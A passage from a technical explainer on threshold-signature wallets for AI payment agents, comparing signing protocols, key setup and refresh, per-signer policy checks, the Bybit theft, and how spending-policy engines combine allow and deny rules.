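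Gennaro and Goldfeder (2018) proposed one of the first practical threshold ECDSA protocols, now called GG18. Their later version, GG20, lets signers complete all but the last round before they know the message. CGGMP21 reduced signing to four rounds and can identify a signer who makes the protocol fail. Fireblocks (2023) recommends adding CGGMP21's key-setup proofs, which detect malformed Paillier keys, to older Paillier-based implementations.

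The DKLs family uses oblivious transfer instead. In an oblivious transfer, one party offers two numbers and the other takes one. The first party doesn't learn which number was taken, and the second doesn't see the other number. To multiply signer 1's 5 by signer 3's 6, signer 3 writes 6 in binary as 110. For each digit, signer 1 picks a random mask and offers both the mask alone and the mask plus 5 times the digit's place value (5, 10 or 20). Signer 3 takes the mask alone for a 0 and the other number for a 1. Its three numbers add up to 30 plus the masks. Signer 1's share is minus the sum of the masks, so the two signers' shares add up to 30. Real protocols add checks against cheating.

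A 256-bit number needs hundreds of these transfers, but the signers can produce them in bulk with fast operations such as hashing. *Threshold ECDSA in Three Rounds* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of communication rounds in this family of protocols to three.

*Threshold ECDSA in Two Rounds* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that matches FROST's two rounds by using class groups, a newer mathematical tool, for multiplication. For three signers, the work before the message arrives takes about 200 milliseconds of processor time, which is about ten times as much as DKLs and a quarter as much as CGGMP21. The protocol sends 4% as much data as DKLs and 10% as much as CGGMP21.

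| Protocol | How the signers multiply secrets | Rounds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FROST (Schnorr) | No need to | 2 | Discrete logarithms are hard to compute |
| GG18 (ECDSA) | Paillier encryption | 8 | Much the same as CGGMP21 |
| CGGMP21 (ECDSA) | Paillier encryption | 4 | Paillier encryption is secure, and two standard problems, Strong RSA and decisional Diffie–Hellman, are hard |
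| DKLs, 2023 version (ECDSA) | Oblivious transfer | 3 | Commitments and two-party multiplication are secure |
| Lyu and colleagues (ECDSA) | Class groups | 2 | Class-group problems are hard |

All the ECDSA protocols assume that ECDSA itself is secure. Each round lasts until the slowest signer has replied. If a round takes 100 milliseconds, GG18's eight rounds take 800 milliseconds and DKLs's three take 300.

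For a company that runs all its own signers, DKLs looks like the better choice because it needs little computation and avoids the Paillier proofs. But its three-round version can't identify a signer who sabotages a payment, which may be a good reason to choose CGGMP21 if rival organizations run the signers.

### Creating the shares

A wallet can be set up by a trusted dealer, a machine that generates the key, sends shares of it to the signers and deletes the original. The dealer briefly holds the whole key, and the signers cannot confirm that the dealer deleted it.

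Distributed key generation avoids this by making every signer a dealer for part of the key. In the example, signer 1 could choose the line 2 + x, signer 2 the line 9 + 3x and signer 3 the line 19 + x. Each signer sends every other signer the value of its line at that signer's number. Signer 1 gets 3 from its own line, 12 from signer 2 and 20 from signer 3. These sum to 35, which is 12 modulo 23, the same share the dealer would have given it. The three lines add up to 7 + 5x, so the key is still 7, but no machine has computed it.

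A malicious signer could send values that don't lie on one line, and the group would discover the fault only when it tried to sign. Each signer therefore publishes its line's starting value and slope multiplied by G, so recipients can check their values without learning the line. Signers usually commit to their contributions before revealing them, since the last one to publish could otherwise steer the public key. The company should confirm that every signer reports the same public key before depositing any money, and make a small test payment before depositing the rest.

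Splitting an existing key is less secure than generating a new one among the signers. Silence Laboratories' *Security Model*, which documents a commercial threshold-signing product, states that the security of an imported key depends on the secure destruction of the original. Splitting the old key does not remove copies from the agent's logs or backups, so if an agent already has a wallet, the company should generate a new key among the signers and move the money to the new address.

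### Presignatures

Signers can do most of the work in threshold ECDSA before they know the message to be signed. They can choose k and γ, multiply their secrets, compute R, and store the results as a presignature. When a payment arrives, each signer sends one short message. *UC Non-Interactive, Proactive, Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Aborts* (Makriyannis, 2020) describes the protocols behind CGGMP21, in which only the last round needs the message to be signed. The policy check therefore has to happen just before that round, when there is first a transaction to check.

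A signer can safely use a presignature only once, because two ECDSA signatures with the same nonce reveal the private key. Restoring a signer from yesterday's backup can cause accidental reuse, since the backup may contain presignatures that the signer used today. Each signer should delete a presignature before sending its signature share, and backups should exclude presignatures.

Stored presignatures also weaken ECDSA slightly. An attacker who knows R in advance can search for two messages whose hashes have a particular ratio and use them to forge a signature. The search gets easier as unused presignatures accumulate. Lyu and colleagues point out that the weakness completely breaks a system that uses presignatures and signs bare hashes, since the attacker can then choose the hashes directly. Their protocol removes the problem by changing the nonce from k to z·k + y when the message arrives,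 where z and y are hashes that the attacker cannot predict. FROST's binding factor has a similar effect.

In most protocols a presignature works with only one key. The wallet company Dfns, where Katz and Urban did their research, hosts about 10 million keys, so it would have to store a presignature for each one or accept delays for some customers. Katz and Urban designed presignatures that work with any key and take about 1.3 milliseconds each to make. Their protocol requires a majority of the servers to be honest and the coordinator to follow the rules. An agent that buys data a few times an hour can do without presignatures.

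### Refreshing the shares

An attacker might steal one share in March and another in September. Share refresh makes the first stolen share useless by changing every share without changing the key. If the key is the sum of two shares, one signer adds a random number to its share and the other subtracts the same number.

With Shamir shares, the signers jointly create a random line that passes through zero at x = 0, and each adds its value at their own x to their share. Adding 3x to the example changes the shares 12, 17 and 22 to 15, 0 and 8. The new line, 7 + 8x, still starts at 7, so the wallet keeps its address. An attacker who combines signer 1's old share with signer 3's new one gets 13·12 + 11·8 = 14 (mod 23) instead of 7.

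The old shares still work with one another, though, so someone with two forgotten backups from March can still sign for a 2-of-3 wallet years later. Signers have to delete their old shares, and the company has to replace the backups at each refresh.

The open-source library *cggmp21 0.6.3* supports key refresh for keys that need every signer, but not for threshold keys such as 2-of-3.

### Two of two, two of three, and a mandatory signer

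In a 2-of-2 wallet, every signature needs both key shares, so either signer can block any payment. The agent's machine could hold one share and a policy signer the other. The policy signer helps sign a transaction only if the policy allows it.

Losing either share means losing the money, so both need backups. A faulty or malicious signer could back up the wrong number, and nobody would notice until they tried to recover the share. Lindell describes a backup that others can verify without decrypting it. The signer splits its share into two random parts, encrypts both and opens whichever one the challenge selects. A false backup passes one such test half the time, so the signer repeats the test 128 times.

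A 2-of-3 wallet can lose one signer and still pay. *DAO to (Anonymous) DAO Transactions* (Qi, Zhong and Wang, 2026) calls this setup a practical balance between security and simplicity for organizations. However, the setup can undermine a spending limit. If the agent's machine, a policy signer and a recovery service each hold one share, the agent's machine and the recovery service can sign together without any policy check.

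In a t-of-n group, a payment becomes impossible once n − t + 1 signers refuse, which is two signers in a 2-of-3 group and three in a 3-of-5 group. The builder therefore needs at least that many signers running the check. The wallet also can't pay anyone if that many signers go offline, so when fewer refusals can block a payment, fewer outages can freeze the wallet.

Making one signer mandatory gives that signer a veto while still allowing some of the other signers' shares to be lost. Suppose the key is 7, split into 16 and 14, which add up to 7 modulo 23. The policy signer holds the 16. The other three signers hold shares of the 14, which are the values of the line 14 + 5x modulo 23 at x = 1, 2 and 3, namely 19, 1 and 6. Any two of them can contribute the 14, but even all three together cannot sign without the policy signer, because their shares reveal nothing about the 16.

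Zyskind, Yanai and Pentland built this arrangement for ECDSA in *Unstoppable Wallets*, with a smart contract as the mandatory signer. The contract runs on Secret Network, a blockchain whose programs can keep data private, and one of the paper's demonstrations is a policy check. A leak from the blockchain would expose only the contract's share, and the group could then replace all the shares. The design assumes that the contract doesn't collude with the other signers.

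Many threshold libraries support only plain t-of-n groups, but a builder can still make the policy signer necessary for every signature by giving it extra shares. In a 4-of-5 group, for example, the policy signer could hold two shares and three other signers one each. The policy signer and any two others can then sign together, but the three others can't sign without it because they hold only three shares.

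Losing the mandatory signer freezes the wallet, so its share needs a backup. Neither the agent nor the other signers should be able to reach that backup, because anyone who restores the share without the policy engine can help sign any payment. The company could instead split the mandatory share among several machines that all run the policy check.

### What the protocol guarantees

Cryptographers define unforgeability with a game. The attacker chooses fewer than t signers to corrupt, learns their key shares and controls everything they send. The attacker can also ask the honest signers to help sign any messages. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a message that no honest signer helped to sign. A protocol is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning, meaning that the chance shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of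 the key length.

By this definition, a message counts as authorized as soon as one honest signer contributes. An attacker who controls two signers in a 3-of-5 group needs only one more contribution, and can get it from an honest signer whose policy check mistakenly approves the message. A reviewer should therefore count a signer with a faulty check as compromised.

Lyu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues use a definition of security in which the attacker chooses which signers to compromise before the wallet exists. Real intruders choose as they go, and security against them is harder to prove. The ECDSA protocols that Makriyannis presented have such a proof. For Schnorr signatures, *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) gives a three-round protocol that relies only on the discrete logarithm problem, whereas earlier fast protocols needed stronger assumptions. The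 difference between the two kinds of security is small for an agent wallet. A 3-of-5 group has only ten possible pairs of compromised signers, so choosing late can improve an attacker's odds at most about tenfold, which still leaves a negligible chance of success.

The guarantee also depends on conditions outside the mathematics. The signers must create their shares securely, use unpredictable nonces and delete each nonce after use. Each signer must get the others' correct public keys through a separate trusted channel, or an intruder could impersonate one of them. FROST's signing messages can travel in public as long as the signers can verify who sent them, but Silence Laboratories requires private connections for its product. FROST and ECDSA both rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and a large enough quantum computer could compute them.

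The threshold is easy to misread because its definition varies. In FROST's specification, it is the number of signers needed to sign. Gennaro and Goldfeder, among others, use t for the number of corrupted signers the group can tolerate, so their t = 1 with two signers means that both must sign. A builder who sets t to 2 in software that follows their convention gets a wallet that needs three signers.

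In a few protocols, signing requires more machines than an attacker must compromise to recover the private key. With three servers, the protocol of Katz and Urban needs all three to sign, but any two shares are enough to reconstruct the key. An intruder who copies two shares can sign alone, without the third server's policy check.

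## Making each signer check the transaction before it contributes

A split key limits an agent's spending only if the signers refuse transactions that break the policy. Signing protocols leave this check to the builder. In FROST's specification, Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate what they sign, giving the example of a digital currency whose signers confirm that a transaction is well formed and that the right people intended it. The arithmetic works without the check, so a signer that omits it will help sign any message.

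### Earlier co-signers

Required co-signers are older than Bitcoin. In *A Method for Fast Revocation of Public Key Certificates and Security Capabilities*, Boneh, Ding and colleagues (2001) split an employee's signing key between the employee and an online server called a mediator. If the company fired the employee, it told the mediator to stop co-signing, and the employee could no longer sign anything.

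The method uses RSA, in which a signer raises the message's hash to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number. Suppose the public number is 33, the hash is 2, and the private key is 7, split into 5 for the mediator and 2 for the employee. The mediator computes 2⁵ = 32 and the employee computes 2² = 4. Their product is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33, so the signature is 29. The whole key gives the same signature because 2⁷ is also 128.

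The mediator saw only the hash, so it could not check what the employee was signing. It checked only whether the employee was on a list of people who had lost the right to sign. It also answered requests from anyone, because its answer was useless without the employee's half of the key. Neither choice suits an agent wallet. A misled agent is still an authorized user, so the signers must check the payment itself. If the agent holds no key share, the signers' answers are enough to make a payment, so they must also verify who is asking.

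In the mid-2010s, Gennaro, Goldfeder and others applied threshold signing to Bitcoin wallets. One early design split the key between a computer and a phone, so malware on the computer could not spend alone and the owner could confirm each payment on the phone. For an agent that makes payments all day, a program has to check them in the owner's place.

### The signer's procedure

Suppose the agent asks to pay a data seller 2 USDC. Each signer should take these steps in order:

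1. Authenticate the requester.
2. Receive the full unsigned transaction.
3. Decode the transaction.
4. Recompute the hash from the decoded transaction.
5. Evaluate the policy.
6. Reserve the amount from any budget.
7. Release the signature share.
8. Log the decision and the policy version.

Authentication comes first because different agents may have different limits. Silence Laboratories' *Architecture* describes a threshold network in which the agent signs each request with a temporary session key that the owner can revoke. Each signer identifies the agent from this key, not from the transaction's contents, and applies only that agent's rules. If the signers skipped this step, anyone who could reach the coordinator could spend up to the limit. Silence Laboratories' *Key Concepts* describes a simpler mode in which the signers authenticate only the application's server. These signers can't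 distinguish between agents behind that server, so an intruder on the server can spend up to whatever limits the policy gives the server.

The signer needs the whole transaction because it cannot work out the recipient or amount from a hash. FROST signs the full message by default, but threshold ECDSA signs a hash, so the builder has to send the transaction along with it. *HOT Protocol* (Volnov, Kuksa and Zhevlakov, 2025) describes a threshold network in which a request to sign a hash also includes the transaction that the requester hashed.

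A signer that doesn't decode the transaction may apply the limit to the wrong number. In a USDC payment, the seller and the amount appear only in the data field. Zyskind and colleagues published part of the code for a signer that limits payments to 1 ETH. The excerpt checks only the transaction's ether amount, so a transfer of 2,000 USDC would pass because its ether amount is zero. The code is a demonstration, but a real policy written this way would leave every token in the wallet unprotected. A signer should also refuse any transaction it can't fully decode.

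The signer has to compute the hash itself, or it may check one transaction and sign another. The signing function in Docs.rs' *mpc-wallet-core 0.1.0*, an early open-source wallet library for AI agents, has this flaw. It takes a transaction and a hash as separate inputs, checks the transaction against the policy, and signs the hash without checking that the two match. A caller could submit a 2 USDC payment to the seller together with the hash of a 2,000 USDC payment to a thief. The library's comments describe its signing protocol as simplified, so it is best read as an illustration. The fix takes a few lines of code, in which the signer encodes the transaction it has just checked, including the account nonce, the fee and the blockchain's identifying number, and hashes the result.

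Each signer then evaluates its own copy of the policy. Silence Laboratories' signers keep their copies on external storage with a message authentication code, a value that only someone with a secret key can compute. Before each decision, the signer checks this code and refuses to sign if someone has altered the record. An old policy restored with its old code would still pass this check, so the signer must also check that the version is current.

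According to Silence Laboratories' *Introduction*, the policy engine denies a request that matches no rule, but allows every request if the key has no policy. An owner who deleted the policy to stop an agent would instead remove all of the agent's limits. A signer would be safer if it refused every request until it had a policy.

If the policy allows the payment, the signer reserves the amount before contributing to the signature. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could each fit within the remaining budget and both go through, even if their total exceeds it.

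The signer computes its signature share and sends it to the coordinator only after the transaction passes the check. The same program should check the transaction and release the share, with no chance for another process to change the transaction in between. If a separate program does the signing and accepts requests from elsewhere on the machine, an intruder can call it directly and skip the check.

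The log entry should record the requester, the transaction's hash, the decision and its reason, and the policy version. An auditor needs the version to repeat the decision later and to tell whether a payment to a banned seller came from a faulty check or an outdated policy. In HOT Protocol, the signers run in enclaves that sign their logs, and outsiders can use those logs to report a signer that broke the rules. A signer should save its entry before it sends the signature share, since a crash between the two could otherwise leave a payment without a record.

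### Presignatures come before the check, signature shares after it

Signers can safely prepare ECDSA presignatures or FROST's first-round commitments before the policy check, because neither contains anything about a particular transaction. An attacker who collects them can't approve a payment with them alone.

The signature share is different because it completes the approval for one transaction. In the earlier Schnorr example, signer 1's key share, weighted and reduced modulo 23, was 18 and its nonce was 4. For a transaction with the challenge 6, its signature share was 4 + 6·18 = 20 modulo 23. Another transaction would have a different challenge, such as 7, which requires the signature share 15. The coordinator can't turn 20 into 15 without knowing the key share, so an attacker can't collect signature shares for a harmless payment and use them for a harmful one.

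Once t signers have released their signature shares for a payment, the coordinator can finish the signature, and a signer that then finds the payment breaks the policy cannot take its share back. Having signers send their shares while the policy engine is still working would save very little time, since computing a share takes only a few multiplications once the presignature is ready.

### How many compromised signers the group can withstand

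Suppose an attacker controls c of the n signers in a t-of-n group. A signature needs contributions from at least t signers, so at least t − c of the contributors must be honest. If c is less than t, every signature needs at least one honest signer. An honest signer with a correct check never contributes to a forbidden transaction, so the attacker cannot get one signed.

In a 3-of-5 group, an attacker who controls two signers still needs an honest one to contribute, but an attacker who controls three can sign anything. If two compromised signers refuse to help, the three honest ones can still make permitted payments. In a 4-of-5 group, an attacker would need four signers to make a forbidden payment, but could freeze the wallet with two.

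The argument depends on the honest signers' checks being correct, since a signer with a faulty check counts as compromised. If f honest signers share a fault, the group blocks the payment only if c + f is less than t.

A signer with an outdated policy also counts as faulty. Suppose a company removes a fraudulent seller from the allowlist of a 3-of-5 wallet, but two signers miss the update. An attacker who has compromised one other signer can combine it with those two to reach the threshold and pay the seller, even though the remaining two signers have the right policy. In HOT Protocol, a service called a gatekeeper chooses which signers take part in each signature, and in FROST a coordinator does. A reviewer should therefore assume that the attacker can pick the signers with the weakest checks.

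### A 2-of-3 wallet with and without the agent

In the earlier 2-of-3 wallet, the agent's machine and a recovery service could sign together without the policy signer. An attacker can use this gap without breaking into the agent's machine. A misled agent will help sign any payment the attacker wants, so c is already 1.

The builder can have the recovery service run the same check as the policy signer, so that a misled agent can't make a forbidden payment. But an attacker who compromises the agent and either of the other two signers can still sign any transaction.

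Suppose that three separately run signers hold the shares and each checks the policy. The agent holds only a credential for making requests. Misleading the agent leaves c at 0, so a forbidden payment would have to pass two correct checks. If the attacker also compromises one signer, the payment still has to pass one correct check. The attacker must therefore compromise two signers to get around the policy. The wallet can still pay if one signer is offline.

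Giving the agent a key share makes sense in a 2-of-2 wallet, where it prevents the company that runs the other signer from spending the money alone. A share doesn't give this protection in a 2-of-3 wallet, because the other two signers can sign without the agent. A credential is better there because it lets the agent request payments without supplying any of the approvals, and the owner can revoke it without changing the key shares.

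### Where to run the policy check

A builder can run the check in a central policy engine, in one policy signer or in every signer. Even with the same threshold, these layouts can give an attacker very different opportunities.

With a central engine, the signers rely on its check and contribute to any transaction it releases. IPTF gives the example of a bank that issues a bond on Ethereum from a 2-of-3 wallet. The three signers represent the bank's compliance, operations and treasury departments. The engine checks the recipient and the limit, then requests approval from compliance, and two signers produce the signature. The bank has only one policy to update and one spending record to maintain. But if an intruder takes over the engine, none of the signers has a working check, so f is 3 and the threshold of 2 gives no protection. IPTF recommends offline approvals for large payments to reduce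 this risk.

A policy signer's veto holds even if an attacker controls all the other signers, so this layout is strong against attacks through the agent or its machine. But if the other signers sign whatever they receive, an attacker who compromises the policy signer can get anything approved. Having the other signers also check each transaction removes this weakness.

Zyskind et al. use a smart contract on Secret Network as the policy signer. Enclaves keep the contract's key share private, and anyone can inspect the contract's rules before trusting it. The paper's security proof assumes that the contract follows the protocol. In tests with five users, each user's final signing step cost less than a fifth of a cent in network fees at the prices of the time.

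In the paper's design for several users, they can bypass the contract's veto if enough of them collude. A signature requires t + 1 users and the contract, but any t + 1 users can also recover the private key by pooling their key shares outside the protocol, and then sign without the contract. If three of five users are required, any three who collude can ignore the spending limit. The paper's single-user version avoids this problem because the user's share alone can't recover the key. That version suits an agent wallet better, although signing with it cost about 1.5 cents, and the prototype left out some of the proofs that the protocol requires.

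In the third layout, every signer evaluates the policy. In Silence Laboratories' network, one signer receives the request and organizes the signing, but the others authenticate the agent, decode the transaction and apply their own copies of the policy before they contribute. Lit Protocol did the same in the threshold network that it has since replaced. Developers wrote their spending rules as small JavaScript programs that nobody could alter afterwards, and each signer ran the program inside its own enclave. More than two-thirds of the signers had to take part in every operation. In a network of ten, that meant seven, so an attacker who had compromised six would still have needed approval from one honest signer.

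HOT Protocol also has every signer make the check, but all of them consult the same smart contract. The wallet's owner writes a contract with a function called hot_verify, which receives the message and returns true or false. A separate registry records which contract controls which key. Before signing, each signer looks up the contract and calls the function. The signers must run their own software to follow each blockchain, so no outside data provider can feed them a false answer. But a mistake in the contract affects every signer. If hot_verify doesn't compare the transaction with the hash, the wallet has the same flaw as the library described earlier. The function also can't change anything on the blockchain, so it can't record spending by itself.

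| Layout | Smallest compromise that allows any payment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Central policy engine | The engine | Every payment depends on one service |
| One policy signer, with no checks by the others | The policy signer | Losing its share freezes the wallet |
| Evaluation by every signer | t signers, or one fault that t signers share | Every copy of the policy has to stay up to date |

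Having every signer check the transaction is the only one of the three options in which no single compromised service can approve anything, provided that no single administrator controls all the signers. For a wallet that holds a few hundred dollars, one policy signer is probably enough and is much easier to run. A company with a large balance should have every signer run the check, since it already pays for several machines and gets little protection against bad payments if only one of them checks the transaction.

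### The Bybit theft and blind signing

On 21 February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a smart-contract account made by Safe, a wallet software maker, and several people had to approve each transaction with their own keys. Without stealing any of those keys, the attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page where the approvers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the approvers' signing devices received a different transaction, which replaced the account's program with one the attackers controlled.

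Approving a transaction without being able to read it is called blind signing. The approvers' devices didn't show clearly what the transaction would do, so all the approvers relied on the same false page. In the earlier formula, c was 0, but f equaled the number of approvals the wallet required. Adding more approvers who used the same page would not have helped.

Decoding the transaction would have helped only if the signer checked the right fields. The malicious transaction called a function named "transfer" with an amount of zero, and a separate setting made Bybit's account run the attackers' code as if it were its own. A signer that checked only the function's name and the amount would have approved it, but an allowlist of contracts would have blocked it because the attackers' contract was not one that Bybit used.

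If the coordinator decodes each transaction and sends the signers a summary, an attacker who compromises the coordinator can show all of them a 2 USDC payment while they sign a much larger one. Each signer should therefore decode the original transaction bytes itself and ignore any description that comes with the request, including the agent's explanation of the payment. If the policy requires a person's approval, that person's device should also decode the bytes, using software that neither the agent nor the coordinator can change.

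Signers that run the same decoder share its bugs. A builder can reduce this risk by using different decoders, but fewer than t signers should run any one of them. If two signers in a 2-of-3 wallet run the same decoder, a bug can still let a forbidden payment through, so that wallet needs three different decoders. A 3-of-5 wallet also needs three, with no more than two signers running each.

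## Writing the policy and controlling who can change it

The signers can enforce only the rules written in the policy. The policy below is for the company whose agent buys market data, usually at 2 USDC a request. It lets the agent pay three sellers in USDC on Base, with a limit of 50 USDC per payment.

### A complete small policy

```
Policy for the market-data wallet, version 1

Rule 1. DENY any request that would let another address
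        take tokens from the wallet.

Rule 2. ALLOW a request if all of these are true:
  a. The market-data agent's credential signed it.
  b. It is a transaction on Base (chain number 8453).
  c. It sends no ether and calls the USDC contract at
     0x833589fCD6eDb6E08f4c7C32D4f71b54bdA02913
  d. It calls the function "transfer".
  e. The recipient is one of these addresses:
     0x41c7...a2e9   price data
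     0x9b03...77d1   company filings
     0xe58a...0c46   news
  f. The amount is at most 50,000,000 units (50 USDC).

DENY everything else.
```

The listing shortens the sellers' addresses, but the real policy must contain all 40 characters of each. The table shows how a signer would evaluate five requests. A dash means the signer has nothing to check because an earlier line has already failed.

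| Request | Rule 1 applies? | a | b | c | d | e | f | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 USDC to the price-data seller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 60 USDC to the price-data seller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| Unlimited token approval for the price-data seller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | – | – | Deny |
| 2 USDC to an address that looks like the price-data seller's | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
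| 2 ether to the price-data seller | No | Yes | Yes | No | – | – | – | Deny |

Rule 1 and line d of rule 2 both block the token approval. USDC's "approve" function takes an address and an amount, just as "transfer" does, so without line d an approval of 50 USDC for a listed seller could pass rule 2 as a payment. Rule 1 will still block approvals if somebody later adds a broader rule, such as one that allows every call to the USDC contract. Circle's contract allowlist is this broad. It checks which contract the agent calls, so a company that lists the USDC contract also permits approvals to any spender, unless a separate recipient rule restricts them.

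A new policy does not cancel approvals that the wallet granted earlier. The company should revoke them before the policy takes effect, because revoking means calling "approve" with an amount of zero, which this policy also denies.

The look-alike address has the same first and last characters as the seller's. A person comparing shortened addresses could miss the difference, but line e compares every character. Staff could still put the look-alike on the list, so before adding a seller, they should confirm the full address through a contact they already trust.

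In the last request, the amount field also contains a 2, but in ether, which is worth far more. The wallet may also hold ether for network fees. If the agent can set the fee, the policy also has to cap it, or the company can keep only a few dollars' worth of ether in the wallet.

It is easy to get a limit wrong when copying a policy between products. Cobo, a custody company that offers agent wallets, counts in whole tokens, so entering 50,000,000 would set the limit at 50 million USDC. Dakota, a payments and wallet provider, counts in millionths but blocks payments at or above its hard cap. A cap of 50,000,000 would therefore block a payment of exactly 50 USDC, and allowing that payment would require a cap of 50,000,001. Ethereum's *ERC-8196* proposes a common format for agent-wallet policies, with an expiry date and a cap per transaction. The cap is in wei, the smallest unit of ether, so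 it does not translate directly into a USDC limit.

### How rules combine

When a policy has several rules, the result depends on how the engine combines them. Cedar, a general-purpose policy language, combines rules cautiously, which suits an agent wallet. It denies every request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it.

Silence Laboratories' engine also lets a deny override an allow. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes an engine in which one permitting policy is enough. AESP is a protocol for agent payments, and its engine tests each request against a policy with eight checks, in this order:

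1. The amount is within the limit for one transaction.
2. The time is within permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on the allowlist.
4. The blockchain is on the allowlist.
5. The function is on the allowlist.
6. If the policy requires a person to review the first payment, the agent has already made a successful payment under that policy.
7. The wallet will still hold a minimum balance afterwards.
8. The payment fits within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

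A request must pass all eight checks of one policy. If it fails any of them, the engine tries the agent's next policy, and if no policy permits the request, the engine sends it to the owner for review. The sixth check covers only the first payment under a policy, rather than the first payment to each seller. If all three sellers were in one policy, a successful payment to the first would satisfy the check for the other two. Using a separate policy for each seller would fix this.

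Suppose the company has a general limit of 50 USDC, and somebody later adds a rule that the price-data seller may receive up to 200. Silence Laboratories' engine and AESP can give different results in this case. In Silence Laboratories' engine, the company can write the general limit as a rule that denies anything above 50. In AESP, the general limit is one policy with a maximum of 50, and the new rule is a second policy with a maximum of 200.

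| Situation | Silence Laboratories | Wang's AESP |
|---|---|---|
| 120 USDC to the price-data seller | Deny, because the general limit prevails | Allow, because the second policy permits it |
| Unlimited token approval | Deny | Ask the owner |
| 2 USDC to a seller when the wallet has no policy | Allow | Ask the owner |

AESP handles the 120 USDC payment better if the company meant to make an exception, while Silence Laboratories' engine does if the second rule was a mistake. For an agent wallet, it is safer for a deny to override an allow, because a mistake then usually blocks a payment instead of losing money. But Silence Laboratories' engine is more dangerous than AESP when there is no policy. AESP has a similar problem because it treats an empty allowlist as no restriction, so if staff remove the last seller from the list, the agent can pay anyone.

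Wang aims to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorized requests and designs a test with 1,500 synthetic requests, but reports no results. AESP's guarantee also holds only if the agent has no way to reach the signing software except through the policy engine.

Splitting one allow rule into several can block valid payments too. In the worked example in Silence Laboratories' documentation, a request passes only if every rule returns "allow". If the company wrote a separate allow rule for each of its three sellers, no payment could satisfy all three. But elsewhere the same documentation suggests that one matching allow rule is enough if no deny rule applies. Putting all three sellers in one rule, as in the example policy, is simplest.

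Other products check rules in different orders. For typed-message signatures, covered below, Fireblocks checks rules from the top and applies the first match. In its example, the first rule allows withdrawals to an approved address, the second blocks all other withdrawals, and the third allows everything else. Moving the third rule to the top would allow every withdrawal.

Under the evaluation order in Dakota's documentation, adding a policy can allow a payment that was previously blocked, although the documentation says that more policies can only block more transactions. A new policy can't override an explicit denial, but it can allow a payment that was denied only because no rule applied to it. For example, if the only policy is an allowlist of sellers, a payment to anyone else fails by default. If the company adds a second policy that allows anything with one signature, that payment can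 pass. In Turnkey, a deny overrides an allow, but the root quorum, the group of users with full control of the account, bypasses every policy. The agent and its server should therefore not be in that group.

Coinbase describes an engine in which a reject rule overrides an accept rule regardless of order, except that an accept rule for a whole project overrides a reject rule for one account. According to another Coinbase page, the first matching rule decides. A builder can test an engine by writing an accept rule and a reject rule for the same harmless request, then trying the request with the rules in each order. If the engine rejects it both times, reject rules take precedence, but if the result changes, order matters.

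### Signed messages that move money

Agents sign x402 authorizations as messages, not transactions. These messages are usually typed, meaning they have named fields for values such as the recipient and the amount. They also have a domain, which identifies the application and usually the blockchain and contract where the signature is valid.

Ethereum's *ERC-3009* defines TransferWithAuthorization, the type of message that authorizes a USDC transfer. It contains the payer, the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times for the transfer, and a random nonce. When somebody submits the message, the USDC contract checks the signature, the times and whether the payer has already used that nonce, then moves the money.

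A signer should count this payment against the limits when it signs, because the company can't control when someone submits the message. The company may not be able to cancel the authorization, because the standard makes cancellation optional. It also can't use the usual method of sending a replacement transaction with the same account nonce, because the authorization uses its own random nonce.

The example policy denies all typed messages, because line b accepts only transactions. To permit these authorizations, the company can add a third rule:

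```
Rule 3. ALLOW a request if all of these are true:
  a. The market-data agent's credential signed it.
  b. It is a typed message of type TransferWithAuthorization.
  c. Its domain names Base and the USDC contract in rule 2.
  d. The payer is this wallet.
  e. The recipient is on the list in rule 2.
  f. The amount is at most 50,000,000 units.
  g. The authorization expires within five minutes.
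```

Each signer needs a clock to apply the expiry in line g. Silence Laboratories' engine uses only the request and the policy, so a builder using it would have to check the expiry separately.

All seven lines are necessary. Turnkey's *Ethereum (EVM)* gives a sample rule for these messages that checks only the token's name and the message type. On its own, that rule would allow a transfer of any amount to anyone. The message type also doesn't identify the contract. Circle uses the same type for its Gateway payment service with a different contract in the domain, so a policy that checks only the type could approve a message for a contract the company never meant to use.

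Restricting the domain is sometimes not enough. Messages for the trading platform Hyperliquid contain an empty contract address and a chain number chosen by the sender's software, so Turnkey advises restricting the fields inside the message instead.

Token approvals can also be typed messages. A Permit message has the same effect as calling "approve", but the spender submits it. Permit2, a contract from the exchange developer Uniswap, uses signed messages to let others take many kinds of token. Rule 1 must cover both. The company should also deny EIP-7702 authorizations, which can make an ordinary account run a contract's code, unless it intends to use a specific contract.

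A single Permit2 message can contain a list of permissions. Turnkey's sample rule for permissions below 100 USDC accepts a message if any item on the list is below the limit, so a message with one permission for 1 USDC and another for 1 million USDC could pass. An allow rule should require every item to comply, and Turnkey has an operator for this. Cobo's engine also matches a list if any item meets an amount condition, so Cobo users should put the limit in a deny policy, which blocks the message if any item is too large.

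Some policy engines can't read the amount in certain typed messages. According to Fordefi's *Set Policy Rules for Message Signatures*, the wallet provider treats such an amount as unknown, and rules with an amount condition don't match. A rule that blocks payments above 50 USDC would miss a signed transfer of 2,000 USDC, and a broader allow rule could let it through. Fordefi does read the spender and amount in Permit and Permit2 messages. For message types it can't read, Dfns recommends a strict signing policy that applies to wallets with a particular tag. A wallet that is missing the tag bypasses this policy.

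Turnkey also provides a rule that denies requests to sign a bare hash. Any wallet with a spending policy should have an equivalent rule. AESP's signing software does not sign hashes it can't interpret, and it sends unreadable requests to the owner.

### Limits for x402 payments

When an agent requests a paid file through x402, the seller's server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", and a list of payment options. Each option specifies a blockchain, token, amount, recipient and time limit. The agent's software chooses one, signs a payment message and repeats the request with the signature attached.

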